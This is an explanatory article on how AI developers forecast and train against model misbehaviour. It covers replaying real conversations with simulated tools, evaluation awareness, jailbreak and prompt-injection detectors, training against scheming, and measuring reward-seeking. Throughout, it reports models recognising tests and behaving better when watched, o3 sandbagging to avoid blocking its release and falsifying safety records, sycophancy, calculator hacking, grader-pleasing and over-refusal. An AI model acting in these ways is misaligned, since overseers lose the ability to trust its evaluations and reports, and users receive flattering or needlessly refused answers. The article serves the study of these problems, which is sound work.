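Tools are especially hard to simulate because their results depend on things outside the conversation. A web search gives different results a month later, and the files a coding agent edited may no longer exist. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous, because it could leak data or damage code during the test.

OpenAI's partial remedy is to have a second language model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 recordings of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator the original recording, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only access to network services. A judge then tried to tell the real continuation of each session from a simulated one. The simulated version fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without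 the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

GPT-5.4 acted as both imitator and judge, so a more capable judge might have noticed differences it missed. Misbehaviour rates provide a separate check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as in the real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

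The method is least reliable when the new model behaves most differently from its predecessor, because the original recording is then less helpful. If both models open the same file, the imitator can copy the recorded result, but if the new model contacts a server that the old one never used, the imitator has to invent a plausible response. The researchers were also limited to sessions for which they had a complete copy of the code.

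### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. It weakens a stress test because the model may behave differently when it thinks it is not being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of dangerous situations when it believes they are tests and in 20% when it believes they are real. If it recognises 95% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 2%. If it also mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, it will misbehave in about 19% of dangerous situations after release.

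OpenAI describes a test in which an early version of its o3 model was told not to use code to help with its calculations. In its reasoning, the model considered using code anyway, noted that someone could inspect the conversation, and decided to obey. It passed, but its reason for obeying would not apply if it thought nobody would see the conversation. A model can also behave worse in a test than in real use, for example if it recognises a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions but wrongly guesses that the test rewards obedience.

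OpenAI's researchers call this kind of thinking metagaming, which means reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. It is broader than evaluation awareness, because a model can reason about a monitor without deciding whether it is being tested. Metagaming also occurs in ordinary use, where manual checks confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real use or a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for metagaming and for explicit remarks about being in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The table gives each result as a percentage of conversations.

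| Source | Classed as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100 | 0 | 29.06 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93 | 0 | 1.46 |

Scheming means secretly working against the developers' intentions, and reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. On two further tests, both private to OpenAI, the model recognised 98.9% and 99.5% of the examples as tests. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved schoolwork or users trying out the chatbot's abilities.

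The AIME figures show that a model can recognise a test when asked, yet rarely think about it otherwise. The 26.8% average for scheming can also mislead, because it comes mostly from one test. That test, about sabotaging safety evaluations, supplied more than half of the examples. The model mentioned being in an alignment test in 44% of those examples, but never did so in eight of the other 14 scheming tests.

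The similarity between real and replayed conversations is unsurprising, since everything before the last reply is real. The replay was also easier in this experiment than it would be in a forecast, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model would have to continue conversations containing its predecessor's replies, and it might detect the difference in style.

Newer models often consider whether they are being tested, especially in scenarios where a wrong result would be most serious. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, and more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with little supervision. Anthropic says that a later model, Mythos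 5, doesn't always put such thoughts into words, so counting remarks in its written reasoning undercounts them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in December 2026 that monitoring was becoming more difficult, and presented its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often the model wonders the same thing in ordinary use. If it does so in 96% of real conversations too, the thought doesn't distinguish tests from use, and the model may behave the same in both.

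How often a model suspects a test also doesn't show how much the suspicion changes its behaviour, which is the main complaint of cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But according to cheema, the company says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Researchers can investigate this by changing how strongly a model believes it is being tested, including through training, and comparing its behaviour.

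Good results are hard to interpret without knowing how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. When AISI tested whether models would continue acts of sabotage, Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. Opus 4.7 may avoid sabotage in general, or it may have avoided it here because it recognised the test. AISI advises caution about these results because models are increasingly aware of evaluations and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

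### Private conversations and public ones

Replaying conversations requires access to what users have written, which is often private. OpenAI used only chats from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it automatically removed names and other identifying details before the analysis. It left out Temporary Chats and business accounts, as well as conversations with attached files, which its software couldn't process. It publishes only overall rates. These restrictions protect users but make the sample less complete. If people who opt out tend to ask about more sensitive subjects, for instance, the forecasts will underrepresent those subjects.

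Outside researchers also can't see the best evidence, because the conversations are private. OpenAI makes the forecasts, supplies the grader and counts the results. Registering the forecasts publicly lets outsiders confirm that nobody changed them later, but outsiders still can't check the counts against the conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could use public conversations instead. They used WildChat, a collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users agreed to their publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these chats, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's private data.

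The public chats gave a fair idea of which misbehaviours were common and which were rare, although there were good reasons to expect them to fail. They were two to three years old, and people who knew that strangers would read them may have avoided personal subjects. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

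The old chats could also bring out new failures. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as in real use, although people had written those chats long before the model existed. This is useful for an outside auditor, because the failure comes from the new model and needn't appear in the original conversation. But WildChat is less useful for choosing between two similar models. In comparisons between pairs of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, results on WildChat correctly predicted which model had less of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

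Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld it from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, presumably because a confident answer alone gives the grader no sign that the model was uncertain.

Predictions from WildChat were least accurate for agentic behaviour, which is how a model acts when it uses tools or works through long tasks. In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll linked to such work, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6, since six of the eight categories behind that average are agentic. A few very large errors probably account for most of the larger figure.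 The general result is still plausible, because short chats from 2023 rarely include long tasks that a model could misreport.

### Agreement with a synthetic audit

A public collection also lets researchers compare models from different companies, which don't share their private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies each answer 10,000 prompts from WildChat. They asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies, without giving it a list of categories.

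They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool. Petri generates artificial conversations of several turns, designed to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception, undermining oversight or trying to avoid shutdown. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency towards good or bad behaviour that also determines what a model does when the stakes are high. In that case, developers could learn something about how a model behaves in dangerous situations from how it behaves in harmless ones. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on everyday faults, such as making things up or agreeing to too much, even though its scenarios target rarer and more serious ones. The agreement would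 then show only that both methods measure general quality. The researchers don't know which is right.

The everyday-faults explanation is plausible because general quality had a similar effect on the image classifiers' scores. If newer chatbots generally behave better, almost any two reasonable tests will rank old and new models similarly. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by scoring Petri's most serious scenarios separately and comparing models of about the same age.

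The ranking may be biased, because an OpenAI model judged models from OpenAI and its competitors. The researchers repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge and found nearly the same order, with five of 105 pairs reversed. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so it could share any bias the first judge had.

### Failures that replays will not find

Even a perfect simulator would probably miss the rarest catastrophic failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

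The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. It found none in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues conclude that any new kind occurs in fewer than about one in 35,000 replies, assuming the audit detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for that assumption is that the audit would have detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release. But calculator hacking was relatively common, so this result shows little about how well the audit would detect rare behaviour.

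Stress tests can target dangerous behaviour directly. A tester who worries that a model will help someone make a biological weapon can ask it a thousand questions about making one in an afternoon, without waiting for a user to try. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could also oversample risky conversations, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. This would help with rare failures that past conversations can trigger.

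Replaying past conversations wouldn't help with new abilities. If a model can send emails for the first time, no old conversation shows what it does with a user's inbox. A tester can create an artificial inbox, plant a confidential message in it and see whether the model forwards the message to the wrong person, but the model may recognise the inbox as fake. Challenging Prompts avoid this problem because they come from real users, but for the same reason they can contain only requests that somebody has already made.

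## Are language models better trained on ordinary use or on attacks?

Developers can use both ordinary conversations and deliberate attacks to train a chatbot, as well as to test it. The most controlled comparisons of the two were done before ChatGPT, when researchers paid people to write training examples either normally or with the aim of fooling a model. Newer models have replaced the ones in those experiments, but the results still help explain when attacks are worth training on.

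### Paying people to fool a model

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned writers to three groups. Every writer read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions whose answers appeared in it. One group tried to fool a model called BERT, another tried to fool one called ELECTRA, and the third had no model to fool. Writers earned 75 cents for every five questions, and those in the first two groups earned another 15 cents for each question the model answered wrongly. The 741 writers produced over 150,000 questions.

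The researchers then trained models on the same number of questions from each group, about 11,300 in the comparison involving BERT. Training on questions that had fooled BERT helped models answer other trick questions. On an older set written to fool RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model trained on the questions that had fooled BERT got 21.9% exactly right, compared with 12.8% for one trained on ordinary questions.

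The pattern reversed on 12 outside collections, most of which were not written to fool a model. BERT did significantly better on nine of them after training on ordinary questions than after training on questions that had fooled it, often by more than ten points. On biomedical questions, it scored 35.1% with the ordinary questions and 23.5% with the adversarial ones. Training on adversarial questions often helped on DROP, whose creators had accepted only questions that models got wrong.

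Questions that fooled BERT were less useful as training data than a random sample of the questions people wrote while trying to fool it. On SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia articles, BERT scored 42.6% after training on the questions that fooled it, 51.9% after training on the random sample and 56.4% after training on ordinary questions.

The bonus seems to have changed what people asked. The researchers set aside 1,130 questions of each kind. Among the ordinary ones, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 respectively among those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates and names, so writers looking for a bonus avoided them. This caused a covariate shift in the training data, and a model trained on it had few examples of things people often ask.

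Mixing ordinary questions with adversarial ones reduced the drop in scores. On questions from school textbooks, RoBERTa scored 5.8 points lower after training on the random adversarial sample than after training on ordinary questions. When the researchers added 23,100 existing ordinary questions to both training sets, the gap shrank to 0.9 points.

### Twenty rounds of attacks

BERT was not retrained while Kaushik's writers were trying to fool it, so they could keep using the same trick. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, retrained their model after every round. The model had to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. The researchers used only ten paragraphs, on subjects such as yellow fever and the physicist Michael Faraday, so that the model could improve quickly.

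One group of writers worked without a model, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers updated with the group's latest sentences. Each group wrote 550 sentences a round for 20 rounds. For the test, the researchers and five other specialists wrote 1,000 sentences about the same paragraphs, without trying to fool any particular model.

The model trained on ordinary sentences was ahead after the first four rounds, but by the end the model trained on the third group's sentences made 26% fewer errors. It scored 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the model trained on ordinary sentences. People scored 93.2%. Adversarial sentences cost about twice as much each because they took longer to write and check, but Wallace and colleagues judged them better value in the long run.

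Updating the model mattered because old tricks stopped working. Writers fooled the fixed model at a fairly steady rate, but they fooled the updated one less and less often and had to find new ideas. The sentences they wrote against the updated model were longer and more varied, and contained fewer clues to the right answer. A model given only the sentence, without the paragraph, answered correctly for 75.4% of the ordinary sentences and 69.7% of those written against the updated model.

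The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Wallace and colleagues tested mainly on the ten paragraphs they had trained on. On two outside collections about other texts, all three trained models did about as well as the model they had started from. Neither study found that training on attacks generally improved performance on unfamiliar ordinary material, and Kaushik and colleagues found that it often made performance there worse. Many rounds of attacks can cover a familiar subject more thoroughly than ordinary writing does, but whether the benefit extends to other subjects needs a separate test.

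### When users' approval becomes the reward

Chatbot developers don't have to pay anyone for examples of ordinary use, and some users also rate the replies they get. To turn ratings into something a model can learn from, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. In a common version, people choose the better of two replies, A and B. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and the scores imply a probability that a person will prefer A:

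P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model scores reply A one point higher than reply B, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person will choose A. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's actual choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write high-scoring replies. Developers can also train the reward model to predict whether a user will press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply.

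In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and published a detailed account of the episode in early May.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said these ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The new reward and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

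Suppose, for example, that a user plans to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total reward, the frank reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If approval makes up half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. The ranking flips when approval's share passes one third, even though the replies and what each reward measures stay the same.

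OpenAI's standard tests before release looked fine, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But the trial measured much the same approval that the new reward had encouraged, so it was poorly suited to detecting flattery. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

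A contrastive test could have checked for sycophancy directly. A tester could ask for an opinion on the same essay twice, once as a user who says she is proud of it and once as one who says she dislikes it, and check whether the model's verdict changes. Ordinary use revealed the sycophancy within days, but only after the update had reached the public. Users also rate advice before anyone knows how it will turn out. The restaurant investor could press thumbs-up and lose her savings a year later, but the training data would include only her rating.

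### Teaching a model to refuse

Safety training needs examples that ordinary conversations rarely supply. Developers collect harmful requests, including disguised ones written by testers or other models, and pair each with a suitable reply, such as a refusal or a safe partial answer. They can then train the model to imitate these replies, or have it write its own and reward the safe ones.

A model trained only on harmful requests and refusals may learn to refuse any request that looks harmful. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it will refuse 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 95% of its refusals will be mistaken. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests would hide this problem, because only about 2% of the refusals would be mistaken.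 Developers therefore also train on harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

The WildTeaming project (2024) searched real users' chat logs for ways people had tried to get around safety training, sorted them into about 5,700 groups, and used language models to combine them into new requests. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 examples of harmful and harmless requests, with plain and disguised versions of each. Models trained on all four kinds resisted both plain and disguised attacks without refusing many more harmless requests, and lost little or none of their general ability. Because models generated the final requests, the dataset doesn't show how common each kind of attack is.

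### Detectors that recognise the dataset

Some developers also use a detector to block attacks before they reach the chatbot. Detectors usually get near-perfect scores on held-out tests. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how well they work on datasets they weren't trained on. He combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. His detectors were simple classifiers whose input was the internal values of a language model as it processed each prompt.

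He scored them with the AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. For a detector based on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on it. The detector then scored the harmless prompt above the attack in 8.8% of pairs, up from 0.4%. With four different language models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

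The detectors were partly recognising where a prompt had come from. Of the 17 datasets in this test, six contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a detector could often classify a prompt correctly just by identifying its dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source correctly 96.6% of the time. For example, emails from the energy company Enron were all harmless, so a detector could learn to classify anything that looked like an office email as harmless. That would be a serious mistake for an assistant that reads email, since attackers can hide instructions there.

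To find these shortcuts, Fomin compared the weight w_j that a detector gives to feature j with its weight w_j^(−i) when dataset i is missing from training. He calls the smallest ratio the feature's retention:

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i)/w_j

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the datasets and 0.2 without the Enron emails. Its retention is then at most 0.1, so its apparent usefulness depended almost entirely on those emails. A feature that identifies attacks in general should have a retention close to 1. Across models, between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts.

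Even on five datasets with a real mixture of attacks and harmless prompts, accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points when the detector had not trained on the dataset it was tested on. Datasets that contain only one kind of prompt therefore don't explain the whole problem. Standard remedies, including adversarial training and giving some examples extra weight, did not close the gap.

Detectors can also block too many harmless prompts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a chatbot will read. One detector scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, but it blocked about a third of the harmless prompts in a set drawn from public collections. Shire and Kim had picked prompts on subjects close to security, so the figure doesn't estimate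 how often the detector would block ordinary users.

Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data almost solved the problem on test prompts that Shire and Kim had constructed in a similar way. It helped much less on prompts from public collections, even when they added more constructed examples. Changing the detector's alarm threshold didn't solve it either. At thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the best detector still blocked about 23% of the public prompts on average. The obvious next step is to test whether training on harmless prompts from public collections would work better, which Shire and Kim didn't do.

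### Can good behaviour spread?

Detectors may be unusually prone to shortcuts, because they learn only to sort prompts into two categories. Training that changes the chatbot's own behaviour has had more encouraging results. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), OpenAI trained a model on realistic scenarios and rewarded traits such as truthfulness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, earlier research had shown that training a model to behave badly in one area can make it behave badly in others, and OpenAI wanted to know whether good behaviour spreads too.

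OpenAI reports that the improvement carried over to tests unlike the training scenarios and persisted when testers put the model under adversarial pressure. This suggests that developers don't have to train on every attack they want a model to resist. However, OpenAI hasn't made the details of its training scenarios public, so outsiders can't tell how closely the scenarios resemble the tests.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce the effect with open models and scenarios they had generated. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B, which improved on new subjects and on separate alignment tests, and became less likely to behave badly when asked to play a harmful character. The results on other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their generated scenarios weren't good enough to teach newer models much, and that those models had less room to improve.

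Training aimed at known failures can also help beyond the tests used to develop it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents design training methods against ten problems, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to attacks. The agents could measure their progress on several safety benchmarks. For each problem, their best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations and on larger models. The methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

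These results are more encouraging than Kaushik's or Fomin's, partly because the agents worked on several benchmarks at once and had to preserve the model's general ability. But researchers already knew how to measure the problems the agents worked on. A developer facing a failure nobody has described yet would have no benchmark to give the agents.

### Training against scheming

Even a large improvement on new tests can be misleading if the model recognises them as tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming, encountered this problem in a study published in September 2025. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written principles against deception before acting. They then counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in 26 kinds of test that differed from the training tasks.

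After training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also remarked more often that they were being tested. To see whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers altered the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning mentioned a test and more common when it didn't. At least some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests.

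The published figures can't show how much. Suppose the trained o3 recognised 90% of the tests and never misbehaved in those. An overall rate of 0.4% would then mean that it misbehaved in 4% of the tests it didn't recognise, which is ten times the reported rate but still well below the original 13%. The study also didn't examine a model already hiding its aims from its developers during training, which is the case that worries many researchers most.

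Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, traced some of this awareness to a stage of o3's training, before any safety training, when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the model better at difficult tasks. During part of that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it wasn't being trained on such tests. It also reasoned more about how its work might be graded, on both alignment tests and engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test thoughts about grading became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

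Later training did not reliably remove the habit. In a test with an impossible coding task, the share of runs with thoughts about grading or oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% by the time OpenAI released o3. In another test, where o3 learned that a high score would block its release, the share rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

A third test gave o3 a reason to falsify safety records. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and thoughts about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say these drops could mean that o3 learned to be honest or that it learned to stop writing such thoughts down.

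### Measuring whether a model wants to please its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a test of reward-seeking that doesn't depend on a model's written reasoning, because a model can act on a thought without writing it down. Reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's work, usually a program or another model.

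They made two copies of the same model and trained them on invented articles and textbooks with opposite messages. In one set, the grader rewards a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python and the user prefers the longer way. In the other set, their preferences are the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If f is the compact style, the grader gap is

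rate of f when the grader prefers it and the user doesn't − rate of f when the user prefers it and the grader doesn't

If the first copy uses the compact style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the user would have a negative gap. Reading a lot about compact loops can't produce the gap, since both copies do that.

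Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of o3 saved at different points during the same kind of training, before any safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. When the test compared only users with developers, the gap stayed small, so o3 hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone. In another test, where o3 could finish a task only by breaking a promise, the late version's honesty depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

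To check the measure, the researchers tested it on a model that others had deliberately trained to cheat its graders. That model's gap on the compact-loop test was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The measure therefore responds to the behaviour it is supposed to detect. But because even the unmodified model had a substantial gap, the gap is more useful for comparing versions of a model than for declaring a model free of reward-seeking.

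The effect may not appear in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the increase. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning with automatic graders always produces reward-seeking, though one attempt on a different model can't overturn the o3 result.

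### What varied training favours

Variety has been one of the more dependable remedies so far. It helped CLIP recognise unfamiliar pictures and Wallace's writers cover a subject thoroughly. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues identify a possible drawback in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026). Their mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward.

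A much simplified example shows why. Suppose a model can do well on a task either by using a trick that works only on that task or by guessing what the grader wants, which works on every task. The trick starts with a weight of 1 and guessing with a weight of 0.01, and the model picks between them in proportion to their weights. The developer can train the model long enough to double the weight of a rewarded strategy ten times.

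If there is only one task, both weights double ten times, and the trick remains 100 times as likely as guessing. If there are ten tasks, the developer has to divide the training among them, so each trick gets a tenth of the practice and its weight doubles once, to 2. Guessing earns rewards on all ten tasks, so its weight still doubles ten times, to about 10. The model is then five times as likely to guess what the grader wants as to use the trick. This assumes that practice at guessing on one task carries over fully to the others.

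The starting point also matters. If guessing had begun with a weight of 0.001, the trick would still be twice as likely at the end. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, has a similar trade-off, in which lowering the initial probability of reward-seeking makes it less likely to win, but enough extra variety can cancel the benefit.

There is some evidence from real training that starting frequency and reward are useful predictors. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its developers predicted how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning from how common each was beforehand and how much advantage it had under the reward. They borrowed the idea from population genetics, where a gene's spread depends on how common it is and how much it helps its carriers. For the average reward R, their equation is

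dR/dt = κησ_R

Here σ_R measures how much the rewards differ among the model's replies to the same prompt, and κη is a constant for the training method. If every reply earns the same reward, σ_R is zero and there is nothing to select. The developers estimated the constant from a single run. Their predictions of how much each part of the reward would increase correlated at 0.79 with the results of 318 runs. They weren't testing the effect of variety, so the correlation supports the general approach more than the specific prediction about reward-seeking.

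Variety also strengthens good habits that help with almost any task. Reading a request carefully is one of these, so it would benefit in the same way as guessing what the grader will reward. The two habits produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards only what users want. The behaviour differs when the grader makes mistakes, for example by accepting a program that passes the visible tests but doesn't work. A model that tries to satisfy the grader will get more reward in those cases, and even a small advantage can add up across thousands of tasks.

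Adding more tasks won't correct this if the graders all make the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues showed that a developer can't remove a misleading clue that is equally reliable in every environment. The grader's approval is perfectly reliable in every training environment because it determines the reward. If a developer adds a hundred new programming tasks but checks them all with the same flawed program, the flaw is the same in every task. She would do better to spend some of that effort finding the grader's mistakes.

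Better graders reduce the reward for cheating, but they can't show why a model behaves well. Højmark and colleagues warn that an honest model and one that is honest only for the reward can look identical while they are being graded. Punishing misbehaviour may then teach the second model only that grading has become stricter. The researchers recommend measuring reward-seeking in versions saved throughout training, so that a developer can see when it starts to grow and which training changes came just before.
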